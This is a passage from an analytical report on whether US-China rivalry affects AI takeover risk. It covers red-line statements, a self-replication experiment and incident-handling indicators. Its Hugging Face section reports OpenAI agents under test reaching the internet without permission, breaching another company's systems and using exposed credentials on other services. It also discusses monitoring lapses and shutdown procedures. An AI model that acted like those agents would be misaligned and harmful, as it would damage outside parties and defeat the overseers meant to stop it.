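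Nobody reported agreed thresholds, a working channel or an exchange of testing practices. The leaders are due to hold a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Scientists and published research

Researchers have shared more than governments have. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines for AI. One red line was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. China was also among the 30 countries that nominated experts to advise on the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. These texts show that leading Chinese and Western scientists worry about the same dangers, but signing one requires little of a scientist and does not bind any developer.

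Published experiments contain more information. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that they had told two models to copy themselves. An American model, Meta's Llama, succeeded in half of the trials, and a Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen, in 90 per cent. The experiment measured an ability that matters for takeover, but because the models were following instructions, it did not show that they would try to escape without being told to. Both models' weights were public, so an American laboratory could repeat the experiment.

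Another of Singer's examples is Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute that developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. If the two teams worked independently, their agreement is more useful than a shared document, because a Chinese official who distrusts Anthropic can rely on the Shanghai lab's results.

Institutional links are weaker. China was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States convened in November 2024. In February 2025, Chinese organisations presented their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

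Continued publication is only weak evidence that rivalry does not affect safety research. Scientists publish to advance their careers, and they did so before relations got worse. Outsiders also can't count the findings that laboratories withhold. The number of papers with authors in both countries would be a better measure. If joint papers on AI in general fell by 40 per cent over three years and joint papers on AI safety fell by only 10 per cent, that would suggest that researchers and their governments treat safety as a separate matter. If both fell by 40 per cent, rivalry would probably be reducing joint work on safety as much as joint work on the rest of AI.

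### Secrecy over cryptography

Events in December 2026 point towards more secrecy. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptography, and the companies had told the government about them.

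Anthropic and OpenAI replied on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public and did not announce a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Her objection is strong if Chinese models are only months behind, because secrecy would then give American engineers a few months to replace weak codes, and after that it would mainly keep the rest of the world from preparing.

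These findings concern cryptography rather than how AI systems fail, so they are not strictly safety information. They matter here because the same result can be used for both defence and attack, as is true of many results about AI. They could also affect takeover risk more directly, because developers use encryption to protect model weights and control access to their systems.

It is hard to tell how much of the agency's request came from rivalry. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to keep a weakness secret to use it. It may also want time for repairs, as a responsible government would even without enemies. If officials began asking companies to hold back research on deceptive models, which has no such use in espionage, rivalry would be a much more likely explanation.

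### From a meeting to a changed practice

Some of these observations say far more than others about whether the two blocs share safety information. The table starts with the weakest.

| Observation | What it costs the governments or companies | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders or officials meet | Almost nothing | Geneva, Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen |
| Both publish the same commitment | Some embarrassment if they break it | September 2026 |
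| The channel has staff and thresholds | Officials have to settle details and answer calls | Not announced |
| One side gives the other a test result about its own model | It reveals a weakness | No known case between governments, though scientists publish results |
| A developer changes a practice because of the other side's result | Time, money or performance | No clear case |

Handing over an unflattering test result can be much stronger evidence that a government wants to share safety information than holding a summit on AI. Suppose, for illustration, that governments that sincerely want to share hold a summit 95 per cent of the time, and governments that only want to look responsible do so 80 per cent of the time. Sincere governments are then only about 1.2 times as likely to hold one. If sincere governments hand over an unflattering test result 20 per cent of the time and the others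 do so 1 per cent of the time, sincere governments are 20 times as likely to hand one over.

Evidence of a changed practice would also have to show what caused the change. Chinese developers have tightened safeguards after criticism by American testers, but they had other reasons to do so. A convincing case would need dates and a comparison. For instance, China might warn Washington in March that a certain training method makes models hide their errors. If the American companies that received the warning dropped the method in April and the others kept using it, the warning would be the likely cause.

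### Less rivalry, or a clearer danger

Rivalry is unlikely to have eased, despite the talks. The day after US agencies made their distillation accusations in September, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a safety slowdown and described a Chinese lead as a grave danger, according to Lim and Kok. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened its chip controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

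More plausibly, the danger had become harder to ignore. By May, American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and the Hugging Face attack followed in July. But better models would have alarmed two friendly governments as well, so technical progress, rather than rivalry, made the danger plain.

Trade diplomacy is a third possible explanation. The two presidents wanted a calmer relationship in 2026, and AI may have been a convenient subject to include. Geopolitechs similarly describes China as treating the AI talks in Geneva as a pillar of the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could test the détente. The trade truce expires in January 2027, though the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. If the truce broke down and AI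 officials still met, fear of a shared danger would be the better explanation, but if the AI talks ended with it, they were probably part of the trade diplomacy.

None of these explanations would make the talks a benefit of rivalry. Two friendly countries would hardly need a hotline to assure each other that a runaway model was not an attack, and their laboratories would probably share far more information. Successful talks would show that secrecy adds less to takeover risk than many people fear, but they could not show that rivalry lowers the risk, because there would be less secrecy without rivalry.

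## How AI incidents are handled when states are in crisis

After an AI system does harm, a government in a crisis may keep it running because it is useful and hide its faults from the enemy, which would give a misaligned system more time to spread. But a crisis could also make officials watch more closely and act faster. No serious AI incident during a war between great powers is publicly known, so the evidence comes from older accidents between hostile states and from three episodes involving AI in 2026.

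### Five things to record

An investigator could note the same five facts about every incident:

- Time to detection, from the first harmful or unauthorised act until someone who can stop it understands what is happening.
- Time to disclosure, from that moment until the people responsible say publicly what happened.
- Whether the rival state was told directly, or had to learn of the incident from the news or its own spies.
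- Whether the owner withdrew the system or kept it in use.
- Whether anyone wrongly blamed a hostile state.

Withdrawal is probably the most informative indicator of takeover risk, because an owner who switches off a useful system gives up its benefits. Time to detection is the least informative about rivalry, since it depends mainly on the quality of monitoring. False blame matters because a government that mistakes the fault for an attack will act against its enemy and may leave the faulty system running, perhaps with more authority than before.

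If rivalry makes AI incidents more dangerous, we would expect system owners to take longer to disclose them in tense periods than in calm ones, and to keep more of the faulty systems in use. A single incident isn't enough to test this, however well investigators document it.

### Accidents between hostile states

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. US-Soviet relations were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided within minutes that the alarm was false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm. The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, and it became public only in the 1990s.

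After Petrov correctly judged a missile warning to be false, engineers modified the warning system and the Soviet Union kept it in service. A state that relies on such a system can hardly switch it off while it fears an attack.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government first admitted the accident about 68 hours later, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. It became far more open over the following months, and in August Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long account of the accident. In September, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

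Rivalry can explain only part of the early silence. The Soviet government also hid accidents from its own citizens, as it did after a nuclear waste tank exploded in the Urals in 1957, so it might have said just as little without the rivalry.

In 2001, a US Navy reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided, killing the Chinese pilot. The American crew landed on the island of Hainan, where China held them for 11 days. American diplomats struggled for hours to reach a Chinese official who could deal with the matter. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused the call and later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for one.

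Rivals have also handled such moments well. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 people. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. President Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could easily have taken them for the start of an American intervention. About three hours after the attack began, Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt.

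| Incident | Time to detection | Time to disclosure | Rival told directly | System withdrawn | Hostile state wrongly blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Liberty*, 1967 | Under two hours | Same day | Yes, in about three hours | Not applicable | Some American officials at first suspected the Soviets |
| Missile alarm, 1983 | Minutes | Years | No | No | By the computer, but not by Petrov |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Within a day | Almost three days | No | Other reactors at the plant stopped, then restarted | No |
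| Aircraft collision, 2001 | Immediate | Same day | Yes, with delays | American flights off China stopped for about five weeks | Each side blamed the other |
| Balloon, 2023 | On arrival or earlier | Five days after it reached Alaska | No warning from China, which then refused a call | Shot down | The two sides disagreed about its purpose |

The United States had a direct line to the Soviet Union in 1967 and to China in 2023, so a lack of equipment doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. Johnson and Kosygin had already exchanged messages on the hotline during the war, and both wanted to stay out of it. China, by contrast, has long withheld military contacts to show displeasure and later offered to restore them as a concession, according to *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023). It suspended such contacts in August 2022 and then, according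 to the Pentagon, "refused, cancelled, or ignored" a series of senior-level talks.

An AI incident line could fail in the same way. If China stopped answering it after new chip controls, the line would be unusable just when each side was most likely to suspect the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. The share of routine test calls that each side answers, especially in the weeks after a quarrel, would therefore be a better indicator than the existence of a line.

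### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates, mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), make the time to detection hard to state. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, but the managers handling it did not understand what the agents had been doing. They had part of the infrastructure rebuilt and let the evaluations resume. Agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July.

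Detection took eight days or about seven weeks, depending on where the count starts. Investigators should record both figures, because the eight days reflect weak monitoring, while the seven weeks reflect a failure to pass on a warning that somebody already had. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

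Hugging Face, the victim of the hack, noticed it before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and said that the company had informed the police. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed nothing until after someone had notified the FBI.

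OpenAI connected its alert to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public the next day, but its first announcement left a lot out. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. The full technical report followed on 26 August, together with an independent one by METR and Redwood Research. A foreign laboratory that wanted to prevent the same failure in its own models would have needed these later reports, so for that purpose disclosure took 38 days rather than two.

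OpenAI briefed the Trump administration about the breach before it told the public, according to a source quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). There is no public sign that anyone told Beijing directly. The United States and China had no AI incident channel at the time, so Chinese officials presumably learned of the breach from public reports.

OpenAI kept the tests going after the outage in early July and began stopping them only after the alert on 19 July. By 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible and barred researchers from using it, as OpenAI (2026) explained in an update. That model was an internal prototype with no customers, so withdrawing it disrupted the company much less than the pause in training described earlier. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, had also taken part, but the company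 said the events did not affect the availability of its products.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure in a way that is relevant to takeover risk. After the most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is now on whoever wants to keep a system running, rather than on whoever wants to stop it. A log of how often staff stop a system under this rule, and how often a manager overrides them, would be very useful evidence, especially if it covered a month in which a rival had just released a stronger model.

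### Five days without a culprit

From 16 to 21 July, the public did not know who was behind the attack. Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so people might easily have suspected China, but Hugging Face named no country. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* likewise reports that the attack was first disclosed as the work of an unknown party.

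Hugging Face, the victim, used a Chinese model to investigate the attack. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish analysing an attack from planning one. It then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Hugging Face would not have had this help if the US and Chinese blocs had refused each other's models, as in the scenario described by the fragmentation argument.

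The restraint over blame is encouraging, but this was an easy test because the target was a private company and the attackers took a limited amount of data. In November, more sensitive American systems failed within a few days of each other. In the newsletter article *It's Too Soon To Say America Wasn't Attacked*, Shalev (2026) lists Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA's classified network among them, and quotes Sean Wiswesser, a former CIA station chief who would not rule out an attack.

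This is evidence of suspicion, but not of an attack. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, notes that the outages and allegations of Chinese spying at Nvidia were still an issue when Trump went to Shenzhen. If an escaped American model had caused one of these outages, officials might have spent the first days looking for a Chinese hacker. Two days after Stan's article, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. He may well be right, but officials who expect attacks to come from Chinese models could be slower to suspect an American one.

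### What followed the Mythos disclosure

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. This was a finding about capability rather than an AI incident, but it belongs here because the government treated it as an emergency and because it is the clearest case in which US-China tension changed an official response.

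In June the White House barred Anthropic from releasing its models to people who were not US citizens, and it later told OpenAI to hold back more powerful models. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the purpose was to keep the technology from America's adversaries. The White House has since lifted both restrictions, in the case of Mythos reportedly to protect the American lead. Rivalry thus seems to have motivated both the restriction on Mythos and its removal.

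Neither decision depended on whether Mythos was aligned. The June restriction governed who could use the model but didn't address what it might do inside Anthropic. A government more worried about takeover would have asked how closely Anthropic monitored Mythos during internal work and who could stop it.

An earlier step is harder to interpret. On 23 April, 16 days after the disclosure, White House science adviser Kratsios accused China of copying American AI on an industrial scale, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Mythos would have made such copying more alarming, but officials must have been gathering evidence for some time, so they might have made the accusation that month anyway.

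### The PHP flaws and the problem of telling everyone

The third episode involved people using AI to find faults in ordinary software. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, showed that the bugs could be exploited and privately told the foundation that maintains PHP. The fixes came out on 21 October.

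Somebody had seen an early sign and underestimated it, as happened at OpenAI in May. Soviet nuclear engineers did much the same when they learned in 1983 of a dangerous effect of the control rods in Chernobyl-type reactors and did not correct it in time. We don't need rivalry to explain any of these mistakes, so an investigator who blamed every overlooked warning on an arms race would badly overstate its effect.

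The maintainers had asked those who knew about the flaws to keep quiet until the fixes were ready, but one company, Chainguard, shipped repairs early. Its chief executive cited reports that attacks had begun as justification, which Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, considers unconvincing. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, however, reports attempts from 17 October, four days before the fixes. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, dates firmer confirmation to 27 October and adds that the security community had come under scrutiny because earlier warnings were slow to come true. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, then gave federal agencies only until that Thursday to act, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*.

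By 28 October, a week after the fixes, hackers linked to China had reportedly used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network connected to the US government (Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*). If the attribution is correct, the breach illustrates the standard argument against telling a rival about a weakness, which is that the rival may use it before others can repair it. But keeping quiet for longer would have been a poor defence, because someone else with a capable model could have found the same flaws. Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

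A full explanation of how an AI model escaped could also help an attacker, as other safety information can. Software engineers deal with this problem by agreeing not to publish before a set date, but this arrangement weakened even among companies that were broadly on the same side. Two hostile governments would find it harder. They could more easily exchange a short warning at once ("check this kind of system now") and share the details after both had made repairs.

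| | Hugging Face breach | Claude Mythos | PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First signs in late May, alert on 19 July | Date unclear | Bugs seen in 2024, danger shown in 2026 |
| Disclosure | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 7 April | 21 October, with the fixes |
| Rival told directly | No public sign | No public sign | No public sign |
| Withdrawn | Internal model yes, GPT-5.6 Sol apparently not | Access restricted in June, later restored | Not applicable |
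| Hostile state wrongly blamed | No | Not applicable | No known error |

### What the war with Iran changed

No public evidence suggests that the war with Iran changed how anyone handled these three episodes. OpenAI and Hugging Face do not mention the war in their accounts, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's report on the June restrictions refers to adversaries without naming Iran. American forces used AI in the war, so any effect most likely occurred in military systems, where the public would be least likely to hear of it.

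No known incident has gone through the US-China incident channel either. The Hugging Face breach happened two months before Washington proposed the channel, and on 11 November The Straits Times still described the channel as something the two countries were going to create. A week later, Stan reported a risk analyst's view that the Shenzhen summit offered room for an AI security hotline, but nobody reported a working channel afterwards.

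The PHP flaws came after the September agreement, but they would have been a strange reason to use the channel for the first time, because no model had acted on its own and the people likely to receive an American call worked for the same state as some of the suspected attackers.

### Incidents that nobody discloses

Someone chose, or was forced, to make the cases above public. Anthropic could have said nothing about Mythos. OpenAI's agents broke rules inside the company for weeks in May and June, and outsiders might never have learned of it if the agents had not later attacked a company that published its own account of the attack. OpenAI's review then found smaller cases, including some in which the models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services.

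American law would not have required much more. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House's unpublished framework for advanced models includes no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release. Congress has passed no law on the subject, and existing state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but only to regulators. Days after OpenAI's announcement, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed a bill that would create accredited auditors and a new official to oversee AI security, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

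This kind of secrecy can make rivalry appear to reduce incidents when it actually increases them. For example, if developers and victims disclose seven of 10 incidents in a calm year and six of 20 in a tense year, the public record shows a slight decline even though the number of incidents has doubled.

When a state hides an incident, a rival's spies are an unreliable source of public disclosure because their agency may keep what they find secret. The CIA learned of the 1957 Soviet nuclear waste explosion within a few years but did not publicise it, and the documents came out only in the 1970s. An intelligence agency that detects a rogue Chinese model may likewise stay silent to protect its source or study the fault.

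A method ecologists use to estimate animal populations they can't count directly could also help estimate how many AI incidents stay hidden. It needs two lists of incidents, one from developers and one from victims and other outsiders. Suppose developers report eight incidents in a year, outsiders report ten, and four appear on both lists. The outsiders have then caught half of the incidents that developers know about. If they also caught half of all incidents, their ten reports imply a total of about 20. The two lists contain 14 different incidents, so about six would be on neither list.

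The method assumes that the lists are independent, but a spectacular breach tends to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. The method also misses any type of incident that neither group ever reports, such as a fault on a classified military network. Still, comparing estimated totals for tense and calm years would be safer than comparing the raw counts. Only one major breach of this kind has appeared on both lists so far, so no estimate can be calculated yet.

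### Whether a crisis makes governments quicker

Fear of an enemy can also make officials more alert. After the 2023 balloon incident, the US and Canadian air defence command adjusted its radar to pick up smaller and slower objects. American fighters then shot down three more objects in three days. President Biden later said these most likely belonged to private companies, hobbyists or researchers. The crisis had improved detection and made officials readier to act, but it apparently also led them to shoot down harmless balloons.

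Some needless shutdowns of AI systems may be worth accepting to reduce takeover risk. A needless shutdown usually wastes money and time, while failing to shut down a dangerous system might have irreversible consequences. Governments have shown that they can shut down very large operations in an emergency. On 11 September 2001, American authorities ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land and cleared the country's airspace within a few hours.

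But the airliners were of no use against the attackers, and fighters took off while the airliners were landing. The same was true of the balloons and of foreign customers' access to Mythos. Armed forces may keep using a system they need, even after an accident. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado over Iraq in 2003, as described earlier, commanders changed some procedures but kept the batteries in the field, and ten days later one of them shot down the American jet.

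A crisis probably makes governments quicker to shut down civilian AI systems and slower to give up the ones they are fighting with. Their reluctance to give up military systems matters more for takeover risk if armed forces have already given AI wide authority. While the most capable models are still mainly in companies' data centres, the readiness to shut down civilian systems matters more, and it was visible in the 2026 restrictions on Mythos. No publicly known case tests whether governments would be slow to give up a military system, because nobody is known to have found a serious fault in an advanced model while an army was relying on it.

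An AI incident during a crisis between states would be better evidence of how rivalry affects takeover risk than another disclosure by a company. If commanders took an AI targeting system offline within hours of an unexplained strike, while the enemy was still firing, that would suggest the fear that rivalry makes shutdown impossible is exaggerated. Leaving the system running because they had nothing to replace it with would support that fear, even if the strike turned out to have an innocent cause.

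## Whether the answer can be learned in time

No single observation so far settles whether rivalry raises or lowers takeover risk. Several weak ones together might, but governments are already making decisions about chips, weapons and agreements while researchers collect them. Whether governments should wait for a better answer depends on how quickly evidence accumulates, whether it could change a decision, and what they lose with each month of waiting.

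### Adding up weak evidence

The probabilities in this example and the next are illustrative. Suppose an analyst starts out 70 per cent sure that rivalry raises the risk, or odds of 7 to 3. To take account of an observation, the analyst multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. An observation with a ratio of 2 changes the odds to 14 to 3, or 82 per cent. Four such observations multiply the original odds by 16, raising the probability to 97 per cent.

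This works only if the observations are independent, so that someone who knew the true answer could not use one to predict the others. One American administration made four of the changes described earlier that look like signs of haste: the halved test office, the board that can waive requirements, the order to rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons, and the shorter review of new AI models. A general dislike of regulation could explain all four. If it does, the analyst who has seen one should expect the other three and stay at about 82 per cent. If each of the other three adds a little information, with a ratio of 1.2, the estimate rises to 89 per cent.

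A likelihood ratio of 2 is too high for most of the indicators, because evidence about a single channel is only slightly more likely under one hypothesis than the other. It would take about 15 independent observations with a ratio of 1.2 to provide as much evidence as four with a ratio of 2.

A change that doesn't happen is also evidence. Suppose a government has a 60 per cent chance of dropping a testing rule within a year of a rival's breakthrough if rivalry raises takeover risk, and a 30 per cent chance if rivalry lowers it. If the rule survives, the likelihood ratio is 40 to 70, or about 0.57, and an analyst who was 70 per cent confident that rivalry raises the risk should lower that to 57 per cent. Journalists report dropped rules more often than surviving ones, so an analyst who relies on the news will come to see rivalry as dangerous whether or not it is. Choosing the indicators in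 advance and recording all of them on fixed dates would correct for this.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a policy that eases rivalry would cut the probability of takeover by 4 percentage points if rivalry raises the risk, but add 2 points if rivalry lowers it. If a government is 70 per cent sure that rivalry raises the risk, adopting the policy now reduces the risk by 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2 points on average. If the government could first learn the answer for certain, it would adopt the policy only if rivalry raises the risk, for an average reduction of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points. Learning the answer immediately would therefore reduce the risk by a further 0.6 points on average.

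If each month of waiting reduces the remaining effect by a tenth, it falls from 2.8 points to 2.5 after one month, 2.3 after two and 2.0 after three. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the answer comes within about two months, though this limit depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Gain from acting now (points) | Gain with immediate certainty (points) | Longest wait that pays |
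|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 months |
| Government is only 50 per cent sure | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.6 months |
| Government is 90 per cent sure | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.5 months |
| Easing adds 8 points, not 2, if rivalry lowers risk | 0.4 | 2.8 | 18.5 months |
| Waiting loses 2 per cent a month | 2.2 | 2.8 | 11.9 months |
| Waiting loses 20 per cent a month | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 months |

A government therefore has the strongest case for waiting when it is very unsure or fears a serious backfire. With the original effects of 4 and 2 points, a government that sees less than a one-third chance that rivalry raises the risk should not ease the rivalry at all without more evidence.

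Real studies can be wrong, and a weak one may be worth nothing. The government is 70 per cent confident that rivalry raises the risk, and a study would change its decision to ease rivalry only by bringing that confidence below one-third. If a study that is right 80 per cent of the time found that rivalry lowers the risk, the government would still be 37 per cent confident that rivalry raises it. It should then ease rivalry anyway, so it has no reason to wait for such a study. A study that is right 90 per cent of the time could change the decision, but it would be worth waiting for only if it arrived within about a month.

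These sums assume that the decision is final. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises two classic results on irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher found in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently later has extra value. Dixit and Pindyck argued in 1994 that an irreversible commitment uses up an option, so it should need a stronger justification. Both results seem to favour waiting, but in a race waiting is also hard to reverse, because nobody can take back the models that developers trained in the meantime. Some policies are also easier to reverse than others, since a government can close a hotline in a day but cannot recall chips it has sold.

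If the government can undo the policy, trying it now is better than making a permanent change or waiting. Suppose the government eases rivalry now, learns for certain after three months whether that was right, and reverses the policy if it was wrong. A wrong policy would then cause only the 27 per cent of the harm that falls in those months. The average gain is about 2.6 points, compared with 2.2 for a permanent change and 2.0 for a three-month wait.

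*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) argues that a small pilot teaches a company how AI works in its own organisation, which it can't learn by waiting, and keeps the larger decision open. Two rival governments could run a pilot in which each gives the other one unflattering test result and watches how the other uses it. The analogy is loose because a rival state might change its behaviour to exploit the pilot, which software does not do.

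### How quickly the indicators produce data

METR publishes the best-known measure of the pace of AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, the longest would grow about tenfold in a year, to roughly seven working weeks.

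| Source of evidence | Time between readings | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Testing periods at one large developer | About two months, if it published the dates | 1.5 times |
| Lag of a leading Chinese developer's models | About four months | 2 times |
| Defence budgets and the yearly review of Directive 3000.09 | A year | 10 times |
| An experiment like the comparison of cadets with civilians | Three years | About 1,000 times |
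| An AI incident while great powers are in a crisis | No case yet | Unknown |

Only the length of testing periods could provide a new figure within the two months of the original example, and developers don't yet publish the dates needed to calculate it. A single figure also wouldn't settle the question, because a short testing period could have many causes. The last two rows describe some of the best possible evidence, but it would take by far the longest to arrive.

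### Measures that wear out

METR's time-horizon measure shows how quickly a test can lose its value. In January 2026 the longest time horizon on its tasks was about five hours. A model released two and a half months after that record-holder had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could do most of the tasks, which left few that could distinguish a very good model from an even better one.

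METR added harder tasks, but this gets more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an article on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but an error in the task times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026),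 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Safety indicators can become less useful in the same way. If a developer knows that outsiders count testing days, it can allow more days but give the testers less access. An indicator that worked for a year would then improve while investigators learned less from it. They would have to replace it with a new indicator that has no past readings for comparison.

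Competition keeps outsiders from seeing some of the best evidence for judging how much time is left. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

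### Forecasters who expected too little

A government deciding whether to wait needs to know how much time it has, and forecasters have mostly overestimated that. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was already $100 billion in July.

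The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

People who work closely with the models have made the same mistake. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By early March, after the 12-hour result, Cotra thought that guess was far too low.

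By contrast, Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers had thought extreme. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

The misses are less damning than their number makes them look. Todd attributes the earlier errors mainly to doubt that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. If other forecasters made the same mistake, their misses are closer to one large error than to many separate ones. Forecasters who have corrected it may now be about right, as Todd's own later predictions were. Still, a government would be unwise to assume that it has more time than the experts say. If it believes that waiting loses 10 per cent a month and the true figure is 20, the longest worthwhile wait is about one month instead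 of two.

### How the answer can come too late

Some options may expire while governments wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a joint pause in AI development by two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes.

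In a joint pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. A follower that started cheating on the first day would catch up in 12 months. If it started after one year, with more chips, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years it would need 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and respond, even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

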